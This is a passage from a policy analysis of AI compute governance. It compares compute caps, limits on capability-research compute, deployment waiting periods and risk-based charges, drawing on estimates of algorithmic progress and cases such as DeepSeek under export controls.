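The conclusion also extrapolates about five orders of magnitude beyond the scaling experiments. The largest Transformer in them had 29 million parameters, and Epoch AI points out that the LSTM runs used less than 10^17 FLOP. If the Transformer's lead grew by 10% less than estimated with each tenfold increase in compute, the estimate at the far end would be about 70% too high. The basic finding is more reliable than the exact figures. When Gundlach and colleagues varied the difference between the two trends by 25% in either direction, the two changes still made up most of the total.

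Their study stops at 2023 and leaves out reinforcement learning. They cite an estimate that the move to reasoning models improved capabilities as much as a tenfold increase in pretraining compute would have, although each answer then takes more compute. If a capability needs 100 times the compute a cap allows, one such change would reduce that to 10 times. Epoch AI adds that capabilities improved over the preceding year without much growth in training compute, which is hard to explain if progress comes mainly from scaling.

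Davidson (2026) objects in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that a comparison between 2012 and 2023 exaggerates what developers would have gained at a fixed scale, because compute grew enormously over that period. Companies probably compare models only months apart, when compute has grown little.

In Davidson's invented example, a company trains a model with 10^25 FLOP in 2025 and another with 3 × 10^25 FLOP in 2026. Matching the second model with the 2025 algorithms would take 10^26 FLOP, so efficiency appears to have risen 3.3-fold. With compute held at the 2025 level, the gain is 2.5-fold. If algorithms must become 100 times more efficient to undo a cap, this correction lengthens the time they take from 3.8 years to 5. Davidson asks AI companies to publish the real figures.

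Cunningham and colleagues report a longer measurement with a fixed target, the loss of GPT-2, a 2019 model. Between 2019 and 2026, better algorithms cut the training time needed to match that loss by a factor of 700, or a factor of about 2.5 per year. The table compares the main estimates.

| Estimate | Yearly gain | Time to close a 100-fold gap |
|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues, runs of 10^16 FLOP | 1.3 times | 17 years |
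| Patel and Han, runs of 10^19 FLOP | 1.9 times | 7.3 years |
| Cunningham and colleagues, GPT-2's loss | 2.5 times | 4.9 years |
| Ho and colleagues, models of 2012–2023 | 2.8 times | 4.4 years |
| Epoch AI's best guess | 10 times | 2.0 years |
| Scher's headline figure | 60 times | 1.1 years |

The first three rows come closest to the conditions under a cap, because they hold the scale or the target fixed. But they cover only small models and leave out reinforcement learning, which has produced much of the recent progress. For planning, it seems reasonable to assume that better algorithms would close a 100-fold gap in two to five years, with a real chance that it would take less time if AI speeds up the research.

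### Chinese developers under export controls

All these rates come from a period when most leading developers could buy more compute every year. A binding cap might slow research by limiting experiments, or it might push researchers toward efficiency. Chinese laboratories are the closest thing to a test, because the United States has restricted their access to advanced chips since October 2022.

The best-known case is DeepSeek, whose designs Bornstein and Bedi attribute to scarcity. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800 chips, according to its December 2024 technical report. Nvidia made the H800 for the Chinese market, slowing the connections between chips to comply with the export rules. V3 has 671 billion parameters but activates only 37 billion for each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. At the usual six operations per active parameter per token, the main run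 took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a thirtieth of 10^26.

DeepSeek's changes saved different resources. Activating only a small part of the model reduced the number of operations, which is what a developer needs under a cap set in FLOP. Using 8-bit numbers for much of the arithmetic made each operation faster but didn't reduce their number. Compressing the model's working memory mainly helped in serving customers. DeepSeek also rearranged the traffic between chips to reduce the time they spent idle. That work is the clearest sign of scarcity directing research, since export rules were the reason the connections were slow, but it wouldn't help a developer limited by the number of operations.

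Later Chinese models also used efficient methods developed elsewhere. Moonshot's Kimi K2 and Z.ai's GLM-4.5 used Muon, a procedure for adjusting a model's parameters during training. Muon came out of a public contest, unrelated to export controls, to train a small language model as fast as possible.

The developers describe the shortage mostly as a handicap. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the company's problem was the chip embargo, not money. In its report on V3.2, a year after V3, DeepSeek attributed the model's narrower knowledge of the world to a smaller training run and promised more pretraining compute. Lin Junyang, then head of Alibaba's Qwen models, said in January 2026 that serving customers took up most of his team's compute, while OpenAI could devote a great deal to research. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the best publicly downloadable model in cybersecurity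 in October 2026 was Z.ai's GLM-5.3, which scored about as well as the leading closed models had six or seven months earlier.

We can't estimate from this evidence how much faster scarcity made algorithms improve. The study of Europe's carbon market could compare regulated firms with similar unregulated ones, but the export controls apply to every Chinese laboratory. American developers are a poor comparison group because they keep their methods secret and may have found the same ones earlier. They also have commercial reasons to economise on compute without any controls. Google researchers, for example, published work on mixture-of-experts language models in 2017, years before the controls.

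DeepSeek was also catching up. Epoch AI notes that it seemed to match OpenAI's reasoning model o1 within months and with less training compute, but by then everyone knew that such a model was possible. It is also unclear how scarce chips were, since companies had stockpiles and smugglers brought in more. And because DeepSeek succeeded, it gets more attention than the laboratories that the shortage held back.

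Export controls limit a country's whole supply of chips, so developers have to divide them among training, experiments and serving customers. A training cap would limit only the compute used in each run. A developer could use the rest of its compute for experiments, which might help it find efficient algorithms sooner than DeepSeek could under export controls.

### The gap that builds up under a cap

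The overhang under a cap can grow quickly. According to Epoch AI, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. Suppose the largest training run anyone could afford grows at the same pace and algorithmic efficiency triples each year.

| Effective compute, relative to the day the cap begins | After 1 year | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|
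| Largest legal run | 3 | 27 |
| Largest run possible without the cap | 7.5 | 422 |
| Ratio between them | 2.5 | 16 |

If the government lifts the cap after three years, a developer can increase its effective compute sixteenfold in a single run, beyond the gains it made legally under the cap. Without a cap, that increase would have taken about 16 months. The jump would be smaller if the cap discouraged investment in chips, and larger if developers had set aside algorithms that work only at greater scale. OpenAI's sudden progress in 2026 may be a small example of such a jump, if gw is right about the two-year backlog.

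felipecalerof calls this a "snapback" and argues that it can leave safety researchers worse off. Their work is most productive when a dangerous capability is close enough to study but has not yet arrived. A short pause well before that period uses up time when they can do less, and developers may then pass through the important months faster than they would have without a pause. A cap that rises slowly through that period would release some of the gap while researchers could still use the time.

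A government can also lower the cap each year so that legal runs never become more capable. The gap then includes the gains from algorithms as well as chips. In the example, it reaches a factor of 422 after three years instead of 16, so a developer gains far more by breaking the rule.

Better algorithms also make the rule easier to break in secret. Barnett notes that training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, which inspectors can find. If algorithms became 1,000 times as efficient, a run that now needs 10,000 chips would need ten for the same training time. At a tenfold gain each year, that would take three years, even if chips got no faster. Inspectors would have to watch ever smaller clusters, and eventually perhaps single consumer chips. Better methods for training across many separate sites would make their job harder still.

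A government cannot take back a published algorithm the way it can, with difficulty, take back chips. Barnett rates continued algorithmic progress as almost impossible to reverse, and concludes that a government that wanted to restrain AI for more than a few months would probably have to restrict some research too.

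## Limiting research compute while sparing safety work

A cap on training runs does not apply to the smaller experiments that lead to better algorithms, and those algorithms soon make the cap ineffective. A limit on research compute would slow those experiments too. Some recent proposals restrict only research that makes AI systems more capable, so developers could continue to do safety research and serve customers.

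### A ceiling on capability research

In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) ask AI companies to disclose how they divide their compute and to have an outside auditor check the figures. Each company would then move compute out of capability research until that research uses no more than a set share of the total.

To prepare the disclosure, a company logs every job on its chips, converts the hours into a common unit that allows for faster and slower chips, and sorts the jobs by purpose. On Larsen and Dean's website for the proposal, they imagine a report every two weeks. It would include an estimated error rate and descriptions of perhaps 30 projects from outside capability research, which the company would pick at random in proportion to the compute they use. The site also gives an example of the shares before and after:

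| Use of compute | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Capability research | 64% | 19% |
| Customer use that the company then trains on | 2% | 1% |
| Other customer use | 19% | 51% |
| Classifiers that check for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Research with minimal effect on capability | 4% | 11% |
| Idle chips | 7% | 7% |

The first two rows count as capability compute, because training on customers' conversations improves a company's models. Together they fall from 66% to 20%.

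Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a stricter limit of 15%, starting in January 2027, would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. They use the term for a rapid acceleration in AI progress once AI systems do most of the research. They doubt that a year is enough to prevent an AI takeover, and want governments to use the time to set up something more durable. The estimate assumes that companies start on time and that the exempt compute adds little to capability. It also depends on how much research slows with less compute.

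Gan (2026) reaches a similar figure with a separate model in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*. The model covers the 18 months from when AI fully automates coding to when it outperforms top human experts. The company's total compute doubles every six months, and the pace of research rises with the square root of its compute. Cutting research's share of compute from 64% to 15% leaves it with less than a quarter of its compute, which at first halves the pace. By Gan's formula, the company finishes about nine months late. If the pace rose only with the fourth root of compute, the delay would be just under six months.

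The delay depends heavily on how fast compute grows, because the limit is a share of a growing total. With no growth, the same cut would cause a delay of 19 months. If compute doubles every six months, a company that obeys the 15% limit will, after about 13 months, use as much compute for capability research as it did before the limit.

### What the exemption does to the cost of safety work

A general compute cap makes every use of compute more expensive. In the earlier example, it doubled the cost of the monitoring model from $25 million to $50 million. If the cap applies only to capability research, the developer can free up chips for the model by selling less compute to customers. Customers pay roughly the market price for that compute, so the model costs $25 million again.

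Suppose a unit of compute sells for $1 million, and one more unit for capability research would be worth $2 million to a developer that has reached its compute limit.

| What one unit of compute costs the developer | Capability research | Safety research |
|---|---|---|
| No limit | $1 million | $1 million |
| Cap on all compute | $2 million | $2 million |
| Cap on capability research only | $2 million | $1 million |

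Only the last rule makes safety research cheaper relative to capability research.

A percentage limit also rewards a company for buying compute for exempt uses. Under a 15% limit, a company that buys 100 more units for exempt uses is allowed to do about 18 more units of capability research. Each of those 18 units is worth $1 million more than its market price, so each exempt unit earns the company a bonus of about $180,000. Customer service earns the same bonus as safety research, so the company has a reason to buy more chips but no additional reason to prefer safety.

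The exemption makes safety research cheaper but doesn't make it profitable. A company that has to move compute out of capability research will first offer it to whoever pays most, usually customers. In Larsen and Dean's example, 32 of the 46 percentage points go to customers and only 7 to research with minimal effect on capability. The limit alone would allow a company to give all 46 to customers.

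Lifland and colleagues suggest a 25% minimum for safety research, which would prevent this. But the minimum gives the company little reason to care whether the experiments find anything, because an experiment that discovers a much better safety technique counts no more toward it than one that discovers nothing.

### How much compute does a new algorithm need?

Under a research limit, every experiment on a new algorithm leaves less compute for training the next model. How much this slows work on algorithmic efficiency depends on how much compute the experiments need.

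Barnett examined 36 pretraining innovations used in two open models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, or in their predecessors. For each, Barnett read the original paper, added up the operations in its experiments where the paper gave enough detail, and estimated the speed of the hardware. The experiments behind the Transformer used about 4 × 10^19 FLOP, on a single machine with eight chips.

About half of the 36 innovations would still have been possible if regulators had limited researchers to the compute that trained GPT-2, and about half if the limit had been eight H100s, the Nvidia chips that many developers used in 2023 and 2024. Nine of the innovations needed almost no operations, mostly because they are faster ways to reach a mathematically identical result, which researchers can check without training a model. Some of these still need a lot of hardware. Researchers tested ZeRO, a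 method for spreading the training of one model across many chips, on the equivalent of about 50 H100s.

Barnett cautions that the research used more compute than the totals show, because the papers leave out failed experiments and later tests at larger scale. But Barnett also says that the researchers had plenty of compute, and that under a limit they would have run smaller experiments and stopped the unpromising ones sooner. Barnett could not study the methods that closed companies keep secret, and left out reinforcement learning.

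Compute requirements have also risen about 2.5-fold a year (95% confidence interval: 1.9 to 3.4) among innovations that needed a significant amount of compute. If that continues, the typical innovation of 2028 will take about 10^24 FLOP and 1,000 H100s, and Barnett thinks caps at those levels might slow progress. Such caps would still be 10 to 100 times lower than what developers used to train frontier models in 2025.

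These results suggest that a 15% limit would rule out very few discoveries. A company with the equivalent of a million H100s could still use 150,000 of them for capability research. The discoveries lost would be ideas that work only in enormous experiments. felipecalerof gives the example of reasoning models, which would not have worked at GPT-2's scale however much research compute was available.

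But Barnett's count doesn't measure how quickly companies find algorithms. A company with a quarter of its former research compute can still run any one of its experiments, but it has to run fewer at a time or make them smaller. It will probably find many of the same algorithms, but later.

### Can AI researchers replace experiments?

A company could make up for fewer experiments by thinking harder about each one. If AI systems do the thinking, research labour could grow very quickly. Whether the limit on research compute still works then depends on how well labour can replace compute.

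*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimates the elasticity of substitution between researchers and compute. This is the percentage by which compute per researcher rises when researchers become 1% more expensive relative to compute. An elasticity above one means the two are good substitutes, while zero means research needs them in fixed proportions, like drivers and lorries.

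The data cover wages, staff numbers, chip prices and compute at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, with 27 observations, each for one company in one year. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers, and companies used far more of it per researcher. Taken at face value, this gives an elasticity of substitution between compute and researchers of 2.58.

But companies may have used more compute only because useful experiments had to grow with their models. Whitfill and Wu's second version therefore counts how many experiments a company could run at the size of its latest models. On this measure, the price of an experiment has risen faster than wages. The estimated elasticity is −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

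A cap would have very different effects under the two values. The table compares total research effort with its level before the cap, assuming compute and labour start out equally important. It also includes an elasticity of 0.89, which Whitfill and Wu got from the first version when they calculated compute prices differently.

| Research effort, relative to before the cap | Elasticity 2.58 | Elasticity 0.89 | Elasticity 0 |
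|---|---|---|---|
| Compute cut to a quarter, same labour | 0.58 | 0.49 | 0.25 |
| Compute cut to a quarter, ten times the labour | 3.8 | 1.3 | 0.25 |

With an elasticity of 2.58, AI researchers soon more than offset the cap, but with an elasticity of zero they add nothing because they are all waiting for the same few experiments. Whitfill and Wu conclude that a software-only intelligence explosion, one without additional chips, is plausible if the elasticity is above one. Below one, it would require ideas to get easier to find as algorithms improve, which they consider fairly implausible. The exact threshold matters less to a regulator, because although an elasticity of 0.89 limits research effort when compute is fixed, the limit in this example is about 80 times the level before the cap.

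Neither estimate is strong. Whitfill and Wu had no direct data on research compute, so they assumed it was always one-third of training compute, a figure reported for OpenAI in 2024. The second version uses the ratio between the two, which their assumption holds constant, and they acknowledge that this estimate in particular could be badly wrong. Cunningham and colleagues call the findings inconclusive and suggest that companies give research teams random amounts of labour and compute. A cheaper option is to ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the staff, twice the compute, or both.

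Newer evidence suggests that some substitution for experimental compute is possible. *TasteVal* (2026), which tests how well AI systems choose and interpret experiments, found that Claude Opus 5.0 got more out of its experimental compute with each increase in thinking time. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) lists other ways around a compute shortage, such as better predictions from small experiments and algorithmic work that needs no experiments. By contrast, *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) assumes that experimental compute is the only input to algorithmic progress. In its model, halving the growth rate of compute also halves the growth rate of the length of tasks that AI can complete. The paper acknowledges that its assumption is contestable.

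Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula between these extremes:

software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

METR attributed 80% of the recent acceleration in Anthropic's research to AI. Tadepalli argues that a company whose researchers become more productive will also buy them more compute, and that counting this extra compute reduces AI's share to less than half. By the formula behind this estimate, cutting capability research's share of compute from 64% to 15% would slow progress to 52% of its earlier rate. The company would need about 3.3 times as much research labour to make up the difference.

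However, AI labour also needs chips, and Larsen and Dean count AI systems that work on capability research towards the limit. A company could switch compute from experiments to AI researchers, but only within its allowance. Any extra labour would have to come from AI researchers that are better or need less compute, and those improvements come from efficiency research. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) simulated whether progress could keep accelerating with a fixed amount of compute. Progress kept accelerating in 49% of simulations overall, but in none of the fifth with the slowest efficiency progress and in 85% of the fifth with the fastest. The model leaves out shortages of experimental compute, so it cannot show how much a research limit would help. Its results suggest, though, that slowing efficiency research matters more than the overall 49% implies.

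A 15% limit would probably slow efficiency research by about half at first. The effect would shrink as AI researchers improved and the company bought more chips.

### Taxes, safety cases and waiting periods

felipecalerof's scheme combines several instruments. It caps the total compute that each company may use for research in a year, and taxes research compute below the cap at a rate that rises as the company approaches it. The cap is for sudden dangers, such as losing control of an AI system, and the tax is for harms that grow more gradually as AI improves. A separate cap on single training runs prevents a company from putting its whole allowance into one giant model. That cap would not be enough by itself, because final training runs take up only about a tenth of research compute, according to one estimate for one company in one year.

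The scheme offers a larger allowance to companies with an approved safety case, which is a documented argument that a system is safe enough for its intended use, but it describes no exemption for safety research. Suppose an approved safety case adds 10 units to an allowance of 100, and each unit is worth $1 million more to the company than it costs. The safety case is then worth $10 million, so safety research earns a return as well as being affordable. However, the reward is more capability research. If the pace of research rises with the square root of compute, the company will progress about 5% faster. The public gains only if the safety case reduces risk by more than the extra speed adds. The regulator also has to judge the safety case, and estimates of risk are prone to error.

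felipecalerof notes that company caps restrain only the leaders, so their followers catch up. In Jensen and colleagues' model of a race, that can make everyone cut corners on safety.

A waiting period restricts which models may do research instead of how much compute research gets. elifland and romeo (2026), in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, describe two kinds of restriction. A lag lets companies use only models that have reached a certain age for AI research, while a freeze bars any model above a certain capability. On November 30, Anthropic's chief executive proposed legislation that would make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly better model to improve future ones (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait. It has also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to January, while smaller-scale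 research continues.

*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) estimates the effects using the AI Futures Project's model. The table shows them alongside Larsen and Dean's estimate for a research limit.

| Measure | Estimated delay |
|---|---|
| 15% limit on capability research from January 2027 | About a year, to an intelligence explosion |
| Wait of 60 to 90 days before each new model does research | About 2 months to full automation of AI research; 3.5 to 5 months to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
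| Wait of 14 days | About 2 weeks and 4 weeks, to the same two points |
| One pretraining run six weeks late | 2 to 3 days, to dangerous capabilities |

Where Lifland gives distributions, they are wide, and the figures are their medians. The measures don't all have the same end point. Lifland also made the generous assumption that the 60-to-90-day wait would begin in January 2027 and apply to every small improvement in a model.

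The training delay achieves so little because it postpones one run but not the research. Researchers keep testing algorithms during the six weeks, with help from the company's existing models, and the later run benefits from whatever they find. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the resulting delay, but even doubling its estimate would give less than a week.

The waiting periods have a similar problem. Gould and Bostock (2026) explain in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* that researchers would keep working with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind. They estimate that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months, and a 14-day wait by 37 days. Like Lifland, they used the AI Futures Project model, so the agreement between the two analyses is not independent evidence.

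Making researchers wait longer to use new models has some advantages over a fixed share of compute. Lifland and colleagues expect a fixed share to gain most of its extra time while AI is still relatively weak. They expect a nine-month wait to gain more of its extra time later, when the danger is greater and safety researchers have better AI systems to work with. The wait also has its largest effect if AI would otherwise improve very fast. Ideally, Lifland and colleagues would let safety researchers use the newest models, which would give them better tools than capability researchers have, an advantage that no compute limit gives them.

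elifland and romeo consider a research limit about as good as a lag or freeze, or slightly better, and would combine them if politics allowed. The limit would slow research immediately and the wait would matter more over time. The think tank IFP would make such measures conditional. Companies would move compute and staff out of risky automated research, and into customer service or safety, only after the research crossed a threshold.

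All of these rules depend on someone knowing what a company's chips are doing. In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) argues that this is true even of waiting periods, which never mention compute, because an auditor who sees only some of the chips cannot tell which models are doing research on the others.

### Should customers or capability research give up the compute?

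Larsen and Dean take the compute for safety from capability research. Gan asks whether taking it from customers would be better.

If the compute is taken from customers, new capabilities arrive on schedule, but customers get less service in the meantime. If it is taken from capability research, progress slows, which gives safety researchers more time before each new capability arrives but also keeps the company at each dangerous level for longer. Customers also wait longer for better models and for the chips that become available when capability research is finished.

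Gan compares the two by how much risk each removes per unit of lost service. The model starts with 50% of compute going to capability research, 5% to safety and 45% to customers. It assumes a 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed, a figure Gan takes from a worked example by Lifland and colleagues. The regulator may reduce service to customers by up to 11.5% of what they would otherwise have had during the 18 months.

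Whether compute for safety work should come from customers or from capability research depends mainly on what happens to the chips when capability research ends. If customers can use all of them, each month of delay means a large loss of service, and taking compute from customers removes about a third more risk than taking it from capability research for the same loss of service. If customers can use none of them, delay means little loss of service, and capability research should give up some compute too. The break-even point comes when customers end up with 63.5% of all compute.

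With customers paying, the safety share can rise from 5% to nearly 15% without slowing capability research. Doing more of the safety work early, while it can still protect against most of the later danger, reduces the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%. Even the best rule Gan tested that also cuts capability research lowers the chance by less than one additional percentage point. If the chance at full speed is 25%, doing more of the safety work early reduces it to 14%.

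These results count against the idea that sparing safety research must mean cutting capability research, but they depend on the starting shares. A cut delays capability research less when its share is already large, and above a share of 64% the answer reverses even if customers can use every freed chip. Gan points out that, according to one frontier company's 2026 accounts, at least 73% of its compute spending went to uses other than serving paying customers. But those uses include safety work, misuse checks and idle chips. If the spending divides up as in Larsen and Dean's first column, 73% outside customers means only about 58% for capability research, which is below the threshold. In Larsen and Dean's own example, the share is exactly 64%. On present evidence, the choice is close to even for the companies that matter most.

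Gan's model also leaves out much of Larsen and Dean's reason for wanting the delay, which is their hope that governments will use the year to agree on stronger rules. In the model, extra time helps only by letting safety researchers learn more. And the model assumes that the danger ends once AI outperforms top experts. If the danger continues, a policy that reaches that point on schedule looks less attractive.

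### Research that serves both purposes

Every proposal that spares safety research requires someone to separate it from capability research, but much research, such as training on human feedback, is both. Research into how a model reaches its answers can expose deception, but it can also help engineers improve the model.

An exemption makes this problem worse, because a project's label changes its cost. In the earlier example, calling a unit of compute "safety research" saves the company $1 million. This saving can affect a company's choices even if it labels its projects honestly. Lifland and colleagues assume in their modelling that using 25% of compute for safety research would advance capability as much as using another 5% for capability research, or a fifth as much per unit. If capability compute is worth $2 million a unit, each unit of such safety research brings the company capability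 progress worth $400,000. Safety research with larger side effects would bring it more, so a loose definition of safety would lead companies to favour the projects that speed up AI.

Larsen and Dean therefore define capability research broadly, as any work that improves capability, even if it also improves safety. AI and human reviewers would sort the jobs. Larsen and Dean admit they have no precise definition, but think the exact line is unimportant as long as no exempt work has large side effects on capability.

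A strict definition pushes companies the other way, because work that serves both purposes would have to compete for the 15%, while research that helps only with safety would not. A company might then cut back on some of the most useful safety work, such as research on training methods that make capable models more trustworthy. The loss may be tolerable, since companies have commercial reasons to do this work anyway, but a regulator should expect it.

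To avoid having to separate safety research from capability research, Lifland and colleagues would count compute towards the safety minimum if the company publishes the results and, with some exceptions, the code. Companies would have little reason to do capability research this way, because they would pay the whole cost and share the benefit with every competitor. But they would also keep their best models and methods out of research they had to publish, which could make the safety work less relevant to the systems that need it. Lifland and colleagues suggest starting with a minimum of about 5%, low enough to do no harm if all of it went to capability research, and raising it if the research proves useful. They also consider keeping the research private and having auditors estimate how much it advances capability, so that the minimum could take these side effects into account.

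Publication also creates a problem for the rest of the policy, because any more efficient algorithm that safety research produces becomes available to everyone, including developers the limit doesn't cover.

felipecalerof's test asks who controls the compute and who benefits. Any compute that a company controls counts as research if its outputs help the company's research in some way. The rule is simple and would catch most borderline cases, such as models that generate training data, but it would probably catch most safety research as well. That fits a scheme that rewards approved safety cases instead of exempting safety work.

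Measurement errors matter more when the limit is tight. Larsen and Dean think strong auditing could keep the error to about 6%, even if companies had a lot to gain from misreporting. If that means 6% of all compute, a company with a 15% limit might be using 21% for capability research, which is 40% more than the rule allows. If research speed grows with the square root of compute, its research would go about 18% faster than the regulator intended. A regulator could set the limit lower to allow for the error, but honest companies would then have less compute for capability research than the regulator meant to allow.

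## Pricing risk so that safety research pays

Limiting capability research requires deciding what counts as capability research. A risk-based charge avoids that decision, because a developer pays less when any of its research lowers the harm it is estimated to cause. The main difficulty is then estimating that harm.

### A bill for expected harm

Expected harm is the chance of a disaster multiplied by the damage it would do. Suppose assessors give a developer's systems a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of causing a disaster that costs $5 trillion. The expected harm is $500 million a year, and a corrective charge would be the same amount. As a formula,

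charge = r × s × h(A × C)

As before, h is the expected harm without safeguards, and s is the share of that harm that remains with safeguards. The government charges a rate of r dollars per dollar of expected harm.

The developer in the earlier examples pays $500 million a year for compute and another $500 million in compute tax. If a risk-based charge replaces the tax, and harm is proportional to effective compute, each unit of compute adds the same amount to the charge. To keep the developer's compute use the same, the charge per unit must equal the old tax per unit, so the total charge is also $500 million.

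A safety technique that halves s halves the charge. That saves the developer $250 million a year even if it changes nothing else. An algorithm that is 10% more efficient is worth about $50 million, half as much as under the tax. The developer can build an equally capable system with less compute and save the market price of that compute, but it saves none of the charge, because the system is as risky as before. For small changes,

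value of a 1% gain in A = 1% × C × m

value of a 1% cut in s = 1% × the charge

where *m* is the market price of compute.

| | Compute tax | Risk-based charge |
|---|---|---|
| Value of a 10% gain in algorithmic efficiency | $100 million | $50 million |
| Value of a technique that halves expected harm | Less than $10 million | At least $250 million |
| Cost of a monitoring model that uses 5% of compute | $50 million | $25 million |
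| Value of that model if it cuts expected harm by 10% | Less than $2 million | At least $50 million |

The small values in the tax column are what the developer saves on its own lawsuits and lost customers.

The $250 million saving from halving s depends on how harm grows with capability. If doubling effective compute quadruples the harm, an equally stringent charge is only $250 million, and halving s saves at least $125 million. The $50 million for efficiency is the same in either case.

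Even with a perfect estimate of the risk, a method that removed all of it would pay for itself at this rate only if it were at least half as efficient as the present one. Lifland and colleagues imagined safer algorithms that are ten times less efficient. The charge would have to be at least $4.5 billion to make those worth adopting.

### What developers do with a safer system

Halving s also halves the charge on each unit of compute. The full cost of a unit therefore falls by a quarter, so the developer buys more. This is another rebound, and it cancels part of the gain in safety.

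A risk limit can also reward safety research. If the limit equals a developer's current expected harm, halving s lets the developer double its effective compute. The table shows effective compute and expected harm under each rule after s is halved, relative to their earlier levels.

| After a technique halves s | Elasticity 2 | Elasticity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Effective compute under the charge | 1.78 | 1.15 |
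| Expected harm under the charge | 0.89 | 0.58 |
| Developer's gain under the charge | $333 million | $268 million |
| Effective compute under the limit | 2 | 1.41 |
| Expected harm under the limit | 1 | 0.71 |
| Developer's gain under the limit | $328 million | $86 million |

Under the charge, expected harm falls unless the elasticity of demand is above about 2.4, in which case the developer expands so much that total harm rises. The developer pays for the extra harm, so society still gains if the rate is right, but if the rate is too low, a useful technique could leave society worse off.

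When demand is elastic, the limit gives the developer almost as large a reward as the charge does, but the public gets no reduction in harm. When demand is inelastic, the developer stops expanding before it reaches the limit. It would then earn nothing from a further technique that halved s again, compared with about $150 million under the charge. A developer whose estimated risk started below the limit never had a reason to lower that risk.

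A limit has one advantage for catastrophic risk, which is that a rich developer cannot pay to exceed it. If safety research goes slowly, development has to wait. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) points out that a government that sets such a limit cannot also promise the technology by a certain date unless it knows the minimum progress safety research will make by then.

Both rules hold up better than compute rules when algorithms improve. Suppose algorithmic efficiency triples, and the market price of compute equals the original tax:

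| Effective compute after efficiency triples | Elasticity 2 | Elasticity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Compute tax | 9 | 1.7 |
| Compute cap | 3 | 2.4 |
| Risk-based charge | 2.3 | 1.2 |
| Risk limit | 1 | 1 |

The growth continues under the risk-based charge, because better algorithms still save the developer the market price of the compute they replace. But the charge rises with every gain in capability, while the compute tax per unit of capability falls to a third of its initial level.

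### Charging developers in a race

Developers that race each other have a further reason to take risks. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models three companies whose systems may cause a catastrophe that destroys the value of all three. Each company counts only its own loss and wants to arrive first. In the model, the companies get through the most dangerous period in 18 months when they race, but would take 69 months under a common rule that served their joint interest.

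A charge could make each company pay for the losses its speed imposes on the others. Gan's figures imply that this would close roughly 60% of the gap in catastrophe risk between the race and the common rule if racing carries a 75% chance of catastrophe, and roughly 80% if it carries a 25% chance. The rest of the gap comes from the contest to arrive first. The model leaves out the public's losses. A charge that also covered them would be much larger and could offset more of the contest's effect.

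Gan's results also suggest that the assessors should count speed as a risk. In the model, forcing every company to spend 25% of its compute on safety, up from 5%, lowers the chance of catastrophe only from 75% to 54%. The common rule, which slows everyone down, lowers it to 4%. These probabilities are illustrative, but a charge that gave credit for safeguards and ignored the pace of development would miss most of the reduction possible in this model. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six leading AI and chip companies signed in September 2026, provides for safety audits but sets no price on risk, no penalties and no limit on speed. Its audits might supply some of the information needed to set a charge.

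Under a risk-based charge, safer companies also pay less than their rivals, which works a little like a subsidy. In their race model, Jensen and colleagues find that subsidising a developer that takes safety much more seriously than its competitors usually does more good than subsidising the others. If the developer is only somewhat more careful, the subsidy often makes a disaster more likely. But a company in their model gets the subsidy because of its beliefs and keeps it even if it cuts back on safety. A discount that depends on the company's safeguards would be less likely to backfire.

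### Risk weights on compute

The most direct way to build such a charge is to adjust a compute rule for risk. Christoph, in *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI*, proposes tradable permits for high-stakes training runs. Independent evaluations would set a multiplier for each developer, and a developer with stronger safeguards would need fewer permits for the same compute:

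permits needed = w × C

Suppose permits cost the developer $500 million when the multiplier *w* is 1. If its safeguards bring *w* down to 0.5, it saves $250 million, just as it would under the risk-based charge. But a 10% gain in algorithmic efficiency may still be worth the full $100 million, because the developer needs less compute and therefore fewer permits. The evaluators can prevent this only by raising *w* when a system gains capability. Christoph's multiplier depends on safeguards and the risk of misuse, so whether it would rise with capability depends on how the evaluators measure that risk.

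The permits also fix total risk-weighted compute, so when developers become safer, they can train more, as they can under a risk limit. Christoph acknowledges that compute is not the same as harm, that someone would have to define high-stakes runs, and that developers might split their work to stay below a threshold. He compares the scheme to bank regulation, which requires banks to hold more capital against riskier loans.

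Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, takes the same comparison further, for the systems that AI companies use internally. His main measure of a model's potential for damage is

effective training compute × autonomy × reach

Autonomy and reach run from 0 to 1, where 1 matches the most autonomous or most widely connected system in the industry. A model with 100 units of effective compute, an autonomy of 0.5 and a reach of 0.2 would score 10. If the company doubled both factors by giving the model more tools and connections, the score would rise to 40. Because the formula uses effective compute, a better algorithm also raises the score, which closes the loophole in a multiplier based only on safeguards.

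A high score or poor results on safety tests would trigger stricter requirements, such as isolation from networks, limits on tools, slower deployment and more audits. Meeting these requirements takes time and money, so they act as a price even without a direct charge. One weakness of the scores is that Mehta measures autonomy and reach against the industry's leaders, so a model's score on both would stay the same if every company's models became twice as autonomous.

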